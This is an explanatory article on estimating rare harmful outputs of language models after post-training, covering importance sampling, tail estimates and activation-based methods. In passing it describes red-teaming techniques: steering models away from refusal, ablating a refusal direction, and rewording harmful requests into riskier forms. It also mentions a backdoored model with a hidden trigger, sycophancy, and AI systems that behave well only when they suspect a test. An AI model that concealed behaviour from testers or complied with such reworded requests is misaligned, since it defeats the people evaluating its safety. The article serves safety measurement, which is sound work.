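# Predicting rare harmful behavior after post-training: base-model tail estimates compared with average rates

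## What average rates and tail estimates measure

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore get a harmless reply thousands of times and then a reply with usable instructions for a poison. Developers mostly describe a model's safety with an average, such as the share of harmful requests that it complies with. Even when that average is low, some failures will happen if enough people use the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average.

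The tail of a distribution is its improbable far end. Here, a tail estimate is an estimate of a very small probability of harm, or of the highest probabilities of harm among the prompts in some distribution. A tail estimate can be accurate for the model it describes and still be useless for predicting how that model will behave after more training, so one has to specify which model is being tested and at what stage of training.

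### Base models and post-training

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with five more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a recipe that starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of prompts and good responses, still by predicting the next token. Next, direct preference optimization trains the model on pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score comes from a fixed rule that checks math answers and formatting constraints, so this stage doesn't directly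 reward harmlessness.

The two phases are not cleanly separated. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family whose base training begins with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and continues with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining". The developers deliberately included instruction data and step-by-step reasoning traces in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, so a harm rate measured on it can't be taken as the rate for a model trained only on web pages and books.

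The measured probability of harm also depends on the sampling temperature and the judge. The temperature rescales the token probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens. In the limit of zero, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token and gives the same answer every time. The judge is the classifier or second model that labels an output as harmful or harmless. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used a judge that gives scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. Every harm probability is the probability that the judge labels an output harmful, so the judge's mistakes affect it.

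### Three quantities

For a fixed model, temperature and judge, the prompt risk p(x) of a prompt x is the probability that the judge labels a sampled response to x as harmful. Angell and colleagues call this query-risk, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

The average rate is E[p(x)], the mean prompt risk over a distribution of prompts, such as last month's user traffic, a benchmark of harmful requests, or the output of a program that writes attacks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found low average rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a finished assistant, on ChatGPT traffic after its release. Another model judged the replies. Out of 100,000 replies, about 110 contained disallowed sexual content, 63 contained harassment and fewer than 5 contained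 extremist material. The count for extremist material could equally result from a tiny risk in every conversation or from near-certain failure in a handful of conversations and no risk in the others.

The worst-prompt risk is the highest prompt risk among n prompts from the distribution. It depends on which prompts are drawn, and adding prompts can never lower it. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose risk is at most τ, then all n independent prompts stay at or below τ with probability F(τ)^n, so the worst-prompt risk exceeds τ with probability 1 − F(τ)^n. Angell and colleagues use this formula to move from a sample of prompts to a larger set of unseen ones. Jones and colleagues instead use a quantile, the threshold that one prompt in n exceeds. For 10,000 prompts, this is the 99.99th percentile of prompt risk. When n is large, the worst-prompt risk exceeds this threshold about 63% of the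 time, so the quantile is a reasonable forecast of the worst-prompt risk but not equal to it.

### Rarity over outputs and rarity over inputs

Harmful behavior can be rare over outputs, meaning that a given prompt seldom leads to it, or rare over inputs, meaning that few prompts lead to it at all. Angell and colleagues study rarity over outputs and found that safety-trained models sometimes comply, over thousands of samples, with requests they refuse almost every time. Alignment Research Center's essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses rarity over inputs in systems that must never take a catastrophic action. It proposes treating a red team (people who search for inputs on which a system fails) as a random process that produces inputs. One can then ask how likely the process is to produce a catastrophic input, even if the team has never found one.

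The choice of temperature can remove rarity among responses to the same prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used greedy decoding for its ten open-weight models, all of them already post-trained. Greedy decoding gives each prompt exactly one response, so every prompt risk is 0 or 1, and a behavior can be rare only across prompts.

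At ordinary temperatures the two kinds mix, and prompt risk can differ enormously between prompts that mean the same thing. One question in the study by Angell and colleagues asks for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated the question's risk at about one in a million for Phi-4, a safety-trained model. They then had another model reword the question 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, and the riskiest rewording had an estimated risk of 0.19. Because that is the highest of 25 estimates, it probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but a gap of five orders of magnitude is hard to explain by selection alone.

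### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A has a prompt risk of 0.001 on every prompt, while model B has a prompt risk of 1 on one prompt in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. Both have an average rate of 0.001, so if each model responds once to each of 10,000 fresh prompts, the expected number of harmful outputs is 10 for both.

The number of harmful outputs has the same probability distribution for A and B, as well as the same expected value. With either model, each fresh prompt is an independent trial with a 0.001 chance of harm, although the randomness comes from sampling the response for A and from sampling the prompt for B. A test that takes a single response to each fresh prompt therefore cannot distinguish A from B, however many prompts it uses.

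Their worst-prompt risks differ greatly. A's is 0.001 for any number of prompts. B's is 1 unless none of the 10,000 prompts is the dangerous kind, which has a probability of 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005.

The average rate is enough for a developer to estimate how many harmful outputs to expect from traffic like that in the test. The tail matters when prompts are no longer fresh draws from the tested distribution.

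Suppose a randomly chosen prompt spreads on social media and 10,000 people send it. The expected number of harmful outputs is still 10 for both models. The actual number will be close to 10 with A, but with B there is a 99.9% chance that nobody receives a harmful output and a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 people do. Repetition can also make A the worse model. If a user picks a request at random and tries it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% with A and 0.1% with B.

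Attackers can choose their prompts and reuse the ones that work. If model A produces harmful output once in 1,000 tries on every prompt, and model B produces it every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, an attacker who tries random prompts needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get a first harmful output from either model. The attacker then has a prompt for B that works every time and can publish it, while the prompt found for A still works only once in 1,000 tries. The worst-prompt risk measures this difference, which the average rate misses because it is the same for both models.

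An average rate can also change when the traffic does. If the dangerous kind of prompt becomes 100 times as common, B's average rate rises from 0.001 to 0.1, while A's stays the same. Williams and colleagues therefore present their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. Eshra and colleagues show how large the effect can be on finished models, though they studied wasteful behavior, not harmful content. They estimated the probability that a model's response to a random string of tokens would exceed 20,000 tokens. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, it was 0.545 when they built the strings from that model's own vocabulary and 0.009 when they built them from a small Qwen model's. Worst-prompt risk also depends on where the prompts come from. In the example, a tail estimate is more stable than the average rate only because B's worst-prompt risk stays close to 1 as long as the sample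 still includes dangerous prompts.

### Why counting is not enough

The obvious way to measure any of these quantities is naive sampling, which means drawing outputs from the model and counting the harmful ones. The expected count in n independent samples is n times the probability, so a rare event usually yields a count of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful output in n samples is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a count of zero shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, but doesn't support a tighter bound at that confidence level. For example, it takes about 3,000 outputs with none harmful to put the rate below one in 1,000, and about three million to put it below one in a million.

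The bound applies to a single prompt's risk if all n samples are responses to that prompt, and to the average rate if they are single responses to n different prompts. In the second case, it cannot distinguish A from B. Separately bounding the risk of each of 1,000 prompts below 0.001 requires 3,000 clean samples per prompt, or three million outputs for the judge to evaluate, and the result still covers only those 1,000 prompts.

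In practice, a behavior can have to occur more often than 3/n before a test reliably detects it. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 ChatGPT replies for new kinds of misbehavior, which makes 3/n about 0.0004%. Their detection threshold was 0.00286%, nearly seven times as high, because they assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new kind only after ten occurrences and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about one in ten). Test sets for particular dangers are much smaller. Jones and colleagues say that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day.

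To improve on counting harmful outputs, an estimator has to use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own text, the model's internal computations, or the pattern of risk among the worst prompts in a small sample.

### From the base model to the finished one

The quantities above describe one model at one point in time. We write p₀(x) for the prompt risk of a base model and p₁(x) for the prompt risk of the assistant post-trained from it. The question is whether a tail estimate computed from p₀ forecasts the high end of p₁ better than the average of p₀ does.

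A base model's tail estimate might plausibly predict the finished model's worst-prompt risk better than its average rate does. Post-training could reduce risk on the common kinds of harmful request but barely change it on a few odd prompts. Those prompts would then set the finished model's worst-prompt risk, and they would have shown up in the base model's tail while hardly moving its average. But worst-prompt risk might also be close to 1 for nearly all base models, since nobody has yet trained them to refuse, and then it could not help predict which finished models will be riskier. Any forecast that uses only the base model must also be the same for every model trained from it, such as the three that Ettinger and colleagues made from the Olmo 3 base: one that reasons at length, one for ordinary chat, and one that went straight to reinforcement learning.

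Angell, Eshra, Williams and their colleagues all measured finished models. Jones and colleagues included two base models alongside the Claude assistants built on them, but they always forecast from a small sample of prompts to a larger one for the same model. A direct test needs p₀ and p₁ on the same prompts, for enough pairs of models to compare the predictors. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three open base models that such a test could start with: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Their developers have released each base model together with a checkpoint after each stage of post-training.

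## Estimating a rare output by sampling from a less safe model

A model that complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 tries still assigns a probability to every compliant answer it could give. Anyone with access to its token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a particular answer. But there are far too many possible answers to add up, and sampling from the model itself almost never produces a harmful one. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a second model, the proposal model, which gives harmful ones often. To correct for the switch, it weights each answer by its probability under the original model, the target, divided by its probability under the proposal model.

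### The estimator

Fix a prompt. Let P(y) be the probability that the target gives response y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge labels y harmful and 0 if not. The prompt risk p is the total probability of the harmful responses, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves it unchanged:

p = Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) · [P(y) / Q(y)] · h(y)

The second sum is an average over responses drawn from Q. So one draws k responses from the proposal and computes

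p̂ = (1/k) Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ), where w(y) = P(y) / Q(y).

The ratio w(y) is the importance weight. If the proposal is 1,000 times as likely as the target to write some harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful output. Each term in the average has expectation p, so the estimator is unbiased. Over many repetitions, the estimates average to p, whichever proposal one uses. The derivation also holds when the target P is a base model rather than a finished assistant.

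The proposal must give Q(y) above zero wherever P(y)h(y) is above zero (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*). Angell and colleagues make the stronger demand that the proposal can produce every response the target can, but the weaker condition is enough because harmless responses add nothing to the sum. If a proposal violates the weaker condition, for instance because the sampling software discards unlikely tokens, the estimate omits part of the risk however many samples are drawn.

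Unbiasedness doesn't make a single estimate accurate. That depends on the variance, which is

Var(p̂) = (1/k) · (E_Q[w(y)² h(y)] − p²).

The variance is zero if w(y)h(y) takes the same value for every response that the proposal can produce. This happens when Q(y) = P(y)h(y)/p, which is the target's own distribution restricted to harmful responses. Every draw is then harmful and has a weight of p, so a single sample gives p. Nobody can use this ideal proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown p and the obvious way to draw from it is to sample the target until a harmful response appears. A good proposal approximates it by producing the harmful responses that the target would produce, in roughly the same proportions. A model that is harmful in a quite different style is of little use.

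### What a good proposal saves

If a prompt has a risk p of 0.0001 and the budget k is 500 samples, the standard error of naive sampling relative to p is √((1 − p)/(kp)), or about 450%. In 95% of such tests, no sample is harmful and the estimate is zero. In the other 5%, one or more samples are harmful and the estimate is at least 0.002, which is 20 times the true risk.

Suppose that a proposal gives a harmful response half the time, and that all its harmful responses have the same weight. That weight must be 0.0002, because half of 0.0002 is the true rate, 0.0001. The estimate then varies only with the share of the 500 responses that are harmful, and its relative standard error is √(1/500), or about 4.5%. Naive sampling would need about five million samples to be as precise, so the proposal reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10,000.

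No real proposal comes near this, because the weights vary between responses. The weight of a response is a product of one ratio for each token, so small differences between the two models' probabilities compound. Suppose their probabilities for a token typically differ by about 20%, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. Over 400 tokens, if the differences are roughly independent, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √400 = 4. A response whose log weight is one standard deviation above the mean then has about 3,000 times the weight of a response one standard deviation below it. As a result, a few responses make up most of the sum.

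The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the ideal proposal Q* and the actual proposal Q, which is the average of ln(Q*(y)/Q(y)) over responses drawn from Q*. A typical harmful response from the target is about e^D times less likely under Q than under Q*, so Q needs on the order of e^D draws to produce such responses in fair proportion. The same rule applies to naive sampling, where Q is the target itself. The ratio Q*(y)/Q(y) is then 1/p for every harmful response, and e^D is 10,000 in the example. For the proposal with constant weights, e^D is 2. Adding the 20% disagreements over 400 tokens raises D by about 8 and e^D to about 6,000, which removes nearly all of the advantage over naive sampling.

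Too small a sample also tends to make the model look safer than it is. The estimate is correct on average only because a few responses with enormous weights occasionally raise it, so a run that misses them gives an estimate that is too low. The standard error from that run will also be too small, because it is computed without the weights that add most to the spread, and the low estimate will therefore look precise.

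Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Foresight* that importance weights also degenerate over long time horizons in simulated physical systems. They show that resampling then reduces the variance. Resampling means copying partial runs with high weights and dropping those with low weights along the way, instead of weighting only complete runs at the end.

### Rare compliance in five finished models

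Before estimating anything, Angell and colleagues measured how often models produce harmful outputs when given the same request many times. They gave five safety-trained assistants 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for testing whether models comply with such requests. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1, for about 3.1 million sampled responses per model.

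| Model (finished assistant) | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, this is the difference between one request and about 56. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe under greedy decoding. Under sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them once each request had about 1,000 samples. This would happen if Qwen2.5-7B had fairly high risks on a limited set of requests and Llama-3.1-8B had very low risks on a larger set. So even for finished models tested on identical prompts, the number of samples can change which model looks riskier.

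The right-hand column is sensitive to the judge, though. It counts a prompt if the judge labels even one of 10,000 responses harmful, so a judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would put 63% of prompts there even if the model never complied. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B is somewhat reassuring, because if false alarms were spread evenly over prompts, wrongly flagging more than roughly one in 50,000 of that model's refusals would have produced a higher figure. But the judge might make more mistakes on another model's refusals if they are worded differently. Some responses are also borderline, such as one from Llama-3.1-8B that counted as harmful but opened with a warning about the law before giving general steps.

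### Building and choosing the proposal

Angell and colleagues made each proposal model by steering the target model's activations away from refusal. Activation steering changes a network's internal vectors while it generates text and needs no retraining. A strength setting controls how far the proposal departs from the target. Stronger steering makes harmful responses more common, but it also makes the proposal's wording less like the target's, so the weights vary more.

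Mixing is one of two further settings that pull the proposal back toward the target. It makes the probability of each next token a weighted average of the steered model's and the target's, with a share α for the target, so no token's ratio P/Q can exceed 1/α. This guarantees the support condition but only loosely limits the weight of a long response. With α at 0.1, a 100-token response could in theory have a weight as large as 10^100.

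Switching deals with length more directly. The steered model writes the first few tokens and the unaltered target writes the rest. After the switch, every probability ratio is 1, so the weight depends only on the opening. In the earlier example, switching after 20 tokens instead of steering all 400 would cut the contribution of the token disagreements to D from 8 to 0.4. This works only if the target tends to continue a harmful answer that the steered model has begun, rather than refuse, because otherwise the proposal would seldom produce harmful outputs.

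That leaves the choice of steering strength, mixing share and switching point. Angell and colleagues look for the combination with the smallest divergence from the ideal proposal, the same D that governs the sample size. They can't draw from the ideal proposal, so they use importance sampling for this step too, in a procedure called the cross-entropy method:

1. Generate responses with many randomly chosen combinations of settings, and have the judge label them.
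2. Keep the harmful responses and weight each by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the random mixture that produced it. The weighted set stands in for a sample from the ideal proposal.
3. For each candidate combination, compute the log-probability that it assigns to these weighted responses, and choose the combination with the highest total.

The third step generates no new text, because each candidate only scores existing responses. For the StrongREJECT requests, the settings were chosen using 10% of the prompts, and one combination per model was then used for all the requests. The chosen proposal had lower error on every model than the proposals it was compared with, which used various fixed steering strengths.

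A proposal suited to one event can do badly on another. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tests two proposal-based methods on generating toxic stories, with both set up for a high toxicity threshold. Reusing the same samples for a lower threshold gave estimates of 0.000195 and 0.000345, compared with a reference value of 0.000515 from naive sampling. The estimates were probably too low because the proposals concentrated on extreme stories and rarely produced the milder ones that also counted at the lower threshold. Estimates of harm may likewise need a new proposal when the judge or its cutoff changes.

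### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues drew 500 to 1,000 samples from the proposal and got estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 naive samples. They reported a 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples, which is useful but much smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the idealized example.

They also tested the method on two kinds of misbehavior that don't start from a harmful request: sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user too much, and hallucination, which is making up facts. They used 20 leading questions for each, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as targets. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer in these tests. This fits the theory, because naive sampling becomes less accurate as p falls, while importance sampling with a good proposal doesn't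 have to.

Agreement with naive sampling is a weaker check for the rarest outputs. With 10,000 naive samples, the relative standard error is about 32% at a true risk of 0.001 and 100% at 0.0001, where the naive estimate is too noisy to be a good reference. Angell and colleagues left out prompts with a naive count of zero, so the smallest naive estimate they could include was 0.0001. Their comparison therefore can't confirm any estimate below that level, and they acknowledge that the naive estimates are less reliable there.

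Some of their estimates are far below it. For one request, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. An estimate of zero means only that the judge called none of the proposal's sampled responses harmful. The Phi-4 estimate might be right, but it could also be this low because the sample missed the responses with large weights.

This matters for the rewording experiment, which included the question to Phi-4 about xenophobic attitudes. Grok-3, a model made by xAI, paraphrased 309 of the requests 25 times each and refused the other four. The paraphrases often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. If the estimate for an original request is too low, the change looks bigger than it is. Picking the riskiest of the 25 paraphrases exaggerates the change further.

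Fresh naive sampling avoids both problems. On 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 new responses to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The method therefore does find much riskier wordings, though the exact ratio is doubtful when the original's estimate is tiny.

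Angell and colleagues list several limits of their work. Steering requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method on a closed model. The judge can be wrong, and a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge doesn't recognize. They took their prompts from small existing datasets, chosen partly because the risks were high enough to check by naive sampling, so the results don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues make the related criticism that this line of work often holds the prompt fixed and varies only the randomness in the response.

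All the tests used single exchanges with models that don't write out long reasoning before answering. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the formula to reasoning models and to conversations with several turns. In both cases, the weight becomes a product over much more text, so the weights should become more uneven unless the proposal can switch back to the target early.

### Sampling without a proposal model

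*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) does not use a separate less safe model. It studies TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that was trained on simple children's stories and never turned into an assistant. The paper estimates how often this model produces two non-harmful kinds of output, text that is very hard to read according to a standard readability formula and text with an extremely high or low probability.

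Their method cuts a completion at some point and has the model rewrite everything after the cut. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favoring more extreme scores. Repeating this produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each text depends only on the one before. In the long run, the chain samples from a tilted version of the model's distribution, in which each text's probability is multiplied by an exponential function of its score to favor extreme scores. Dorman and colleagues ran chains with tilts of increasing strength and combined them into one estimate of the original distribution, using weights that undo the tilts.

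With about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary samples would use, this method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. Some estimates far in the tail still changed by nearly 100% when the chains ran twice as long, so Dorman and colleagues trust only their order of magnitude.

Re and colleagues later repeated the readability experiment and got more precise estimates from the same kind of sample. At each point in a text, their method averages over all possible next tokens, using the model's probabilities for them, instead of relying only on the token that was drawn. This reduced the variance by a median of 12%, which they equate to about 900,000 extra generations in an experiment with 6.68 million.

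The chain is hard to use for harm mainly because it needs a score that changes gradually as the text changes. Readability scores change this way, so the chain can move toward extreme values in small steps. A judge that gives zero to nearly every response provides no gradual increases for the chain to follow, and Dorman and colleagues say one would first have to construct a smoother measure that tracks the property of interest.

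### Extrapolating between a safer and a less safe model

Importance sampling uses only the two end points, the target and the proposal. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, measure compliance at points in between and extend the trend. They call the method Logit Path Extrapolation. Logits are the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. At every token, the method blends the logits of two models:

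blended logits = α · (target's logits) + (1 − α) · (less safe model's logits)

The blend is the less safe model at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. In the test, the target was Qwen 3 4B, a finished assistant, and the less safe model was a copy of it edited to remove an internal direction associated with refusing. Moving α from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't retrace post-training, which started from a different model, the base model.

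Pernice and Aranguri noticed that once the compliance rate on a prompt is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. Suppose a blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7. The rate drops tenfold for each step of 0.1, so extending the line three more steps, to the target at α = 1, gives an estimate of one in 100,000 without requiring any samples from the target.

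The full procedure starts near the target and moves toward the less safe model, drawing 10 responses at each step until at least half comply. It then moves back toward the target, drawing 13 to 100 responses per step, and stops at the first step with no compliant response. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the compliance rates.

They tested this on HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, using only the prompts among its 200 standard requests that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 responses. The task was to distinguish prompts with at least one compliant response in 100,000 from prompts with none. Logit Path Extrapolation did this as well as naive sampling with up to 30 times as many responses. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group gets a higher score than one from the second. AUROC depends only on the order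 of the scores, so estimates that were all 10 times too high would do equally well. The test therefore shows a saving in finding the riskier prompts but doesn't establish the same saving in estimating how risky they are.

The method also did better than importance sampling in this test, but it was not compared with the version that Angell and colleagues recommend. Pernice and Aranguri drew whole responses from the edited model, without mixing, switching back to the target or searching for good settings. The weights should vary most in that case, so a tuned proposal might well narrow the gap.

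Importance sampling converges on the right answer for any proposal that meets the support condition, although it may take impractically long. Logit Path Extrapolation is right only if the straight line continues all the way to the target, and more samples won't correct the error if the line bends. Pernice and Aranguri say that the relation is empirical and may fail in other settings. Even if the line is straight, small errors grow with distance. In the example above, misjudging the slope by 10% over the last three steps changes the answer by a factor of two. However, the method needs no importance weights, so long outputs cause no special difficulty. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to whole test procedures that end in a pass or a fail, including conversations with several turns.

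### Amplifying what a training run changed

The same arithmetic can go past the end of the path. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) compares a model before and after some stage of training and exaggerates the difference:

amplified logits = logits after + α · (logits after − logits before)

Sampling from the amplified logits makes a side effect of the training more common and so easier to spot. In one test, Aranguri and McGrath took Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, already an assistant, and trained it further on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the resulting model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries, and the amplified version did so about once in 30. In another test, a model with a hidden behavior tied to a trigger showed that behavior without the trigger in one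 response in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50.

Aranguri and McGrath offer amplification as a way to find behaviors that other tools can then measure. They point out that it would overstate how often a behavior occurs, so it doesn't give a probability estimate on its own. In principle, the amplified model could serve as the proposal distribution in importance sampling, and the weights would correct the overstatement.

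Of these methods, only their third test tracks the risk of a single prompt through a stage of training. They compared OLMo 2 1B before and after its last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, so the starting model was already an assistant, not a base model. On one mildly harmful request, for an unkind remark about a birthday party, the starting model refused in all 50,000 samples, while the final model complied about once in 100. By the 3/n rule, the risk at the start was probably below 0.00006, so this stage probably raised it by a factor of at least about 160.

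Even a perfect estimate of the risk at the start of training would not have predicted the final rate. After 5% of the run, ordinary sampling still found no compliance in 50,000 tries, but the amplified model complied about once in 25. This warning depended on the direction in which training was moving the model, which could only be seen using a checkpoint from partway through the run.

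## Estimating rare outputs from a model's activations

Importance sampling gives an estimate above zero only if at least one sampled output is harmful. When harm depends on an unusual prompt, someone has to find one first, and there are too many possible prompts to search thoroughly. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding any input that causes one.

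Its essay describes a hypothetical detector that flags an AI system's proposed action only if the action is extreme in 20 particular ways at once. Suppose each of the 20 is produced by a different internal feature of the system, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a 10^-40 chance that all 20 are active together. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate each feature's probability, but no feasible number of random samples would show all 20 active at once. If the features are not independent, the multiplication is invalid. For example, if the same inputs activated all 20, the probability would be one in 100.

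*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an example where it is easy to estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. Suppose a model outputs a 256-bit string, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a particular hash, but the hash function behaves like a random one, so the probability of that hash is about 1 in 2^256.

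The essay focuses especially on AI systems that deliberately behave well whenever they suspect a test. Such a system might slip up too rarely for a search to catch it. According to the essay, accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, but a rough one might be enough to distinguish a system that occasionally chooses a catastrophic action from one that could do so only by accident.

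### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton turned this goal into a formal problem called low-probability estimation. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the output, the task is to estimate

Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small to measure by counting. In their test, x is a string of random tokens drawn independently of one another, and the model uses greedy decoding to choose the next token. The property is that this next token is a particular target token t, which happens when t gets the highest logit. Because of the greedy decoding, the event is rare only over inputs, and its unknown probability p is an average rate, just a very small one.

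The models are tiny transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. They are base models, with no post-training. The eight input distributions include random hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, and strings of capital letters after the words "He screamed". For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counted how often each token was the model's most likely next token. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

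Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 65,000 model runs. Even the most common targets would appear less than once on average in that many random inputs, so naive sampling would nearly always estimate zero. The reference values come from 4.3 billion runs and are still rough for the rarest targets. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in that many runs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

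### Searching for triggering inputs

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the input instead of the response. They draw inputs from an altered distribution Q and weight each hit by D(x)/Q(x).

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, or token-by-token search, builds Q by changing the token probabilities at each position separately:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current Q, which at the start is D.
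2. For each input, compute the gradient of the target's logit. This approximates how much the logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. Averaging over the batch gives a score s for every token at every position.
3. Multiply each token's original probability by exp(s/T) and rescale the results to sum to 1. A smaller T moves Q further from D.
4. Repeat with a running average of the scores, and average the weighted hits over all batches.

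This procedure scores each position separately, so it can't account for combinations of tokens. For instance, if the target appears only when the last two tokens match, the right choice for each position depends on the other.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, or random-walk search, can handle combinations of tokens. It sets Q(x) proportional to D(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t(x) is the target's logit on the whole input. The algorithm can't sample from Q directly, so it runs a Markov chain, as Dorman and colleagues do for completions. Each step changes one token of the input, using the gradient to propose the replacement. The algorithm then discards the early steps and takes a weighted count of the hits among the remaining inputs.

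### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

The third method needs no triggering input. Just before it computes the logits, each of these models has a vector v of 512 activations, and a single matrix multiplication converts v into the logits. One can therefore work out which vectors would lead to the target token even if no sampled input has produced such a vector. Wu and Hilton call the method Quadratic Logit Decomposition. It works as follows:

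1. Run the model on n random inputs and record v for each.
2. Whiten the vectors. This means subtracting their mean μ and applying a linear transformation, u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where AAᵀ is their covariance matrix. Every coordinate of u then has a variance of 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the target has the highest logit, and call its direction d. If the activations followed a normal distribution, this vector would be the likeliest one to produce the target.
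4. Split each u into a part a along d and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs. This turns n samples into n² candidates. The estimate is the share of candidates that lead to the target:

p̂ = (1/n²) · (number of pairs i, j for which a(i) + b(j) gives the target)

The test's budget of 65,536 samples gives about 4.3 billion candidates, the same as the number of runs used to compute the reference values. The computer can count the candidates that lead to the target without constructing them all, because for a given remainder, the values of a that do so form a single interval. It sorts the n values of a and counts how many fall inside that interval. The same recorded activations can also be reused for every target token, whereas both searches have to start again for each one.

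Recombining helps more when the two parts contribute more evenly. Wu and Hilton consider two independent, normally distributed numbers, a and b. If the target appears whenever a alone exceeds some threshold, recombining adds nothing, and finding the target takes about 1/p samples. If the target depends on a + b, it takes about 1/√p. When p is one in 100 million, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million.

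### How dependence biases the estimate

Step 5 treats a and b as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a and b are single numbers and the target appears when a + b is above 15. On 999 of every 1,000 inputs, each number is 1 or −1. On the remaining input, each is 10 or −10. The signs are all random and independent, so the correlation between a and b is zero.

The target appears only when a and b are both +10, which happens on a quarter of the unusual inputs, or one input in 4,000. After recombination, a and b are each +10 in one case in 2,000, independently of each other. The estimate is therefore one in four million, which is 1,000 times too low.

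Now suppose that a and b are never large on the same input. One input in 1,000 has a large a and a small b, and another one in 1,000 has a small a and a large b. The correlation is still zero and the method still gives one in four million, which is too high because the target can't appear at all.

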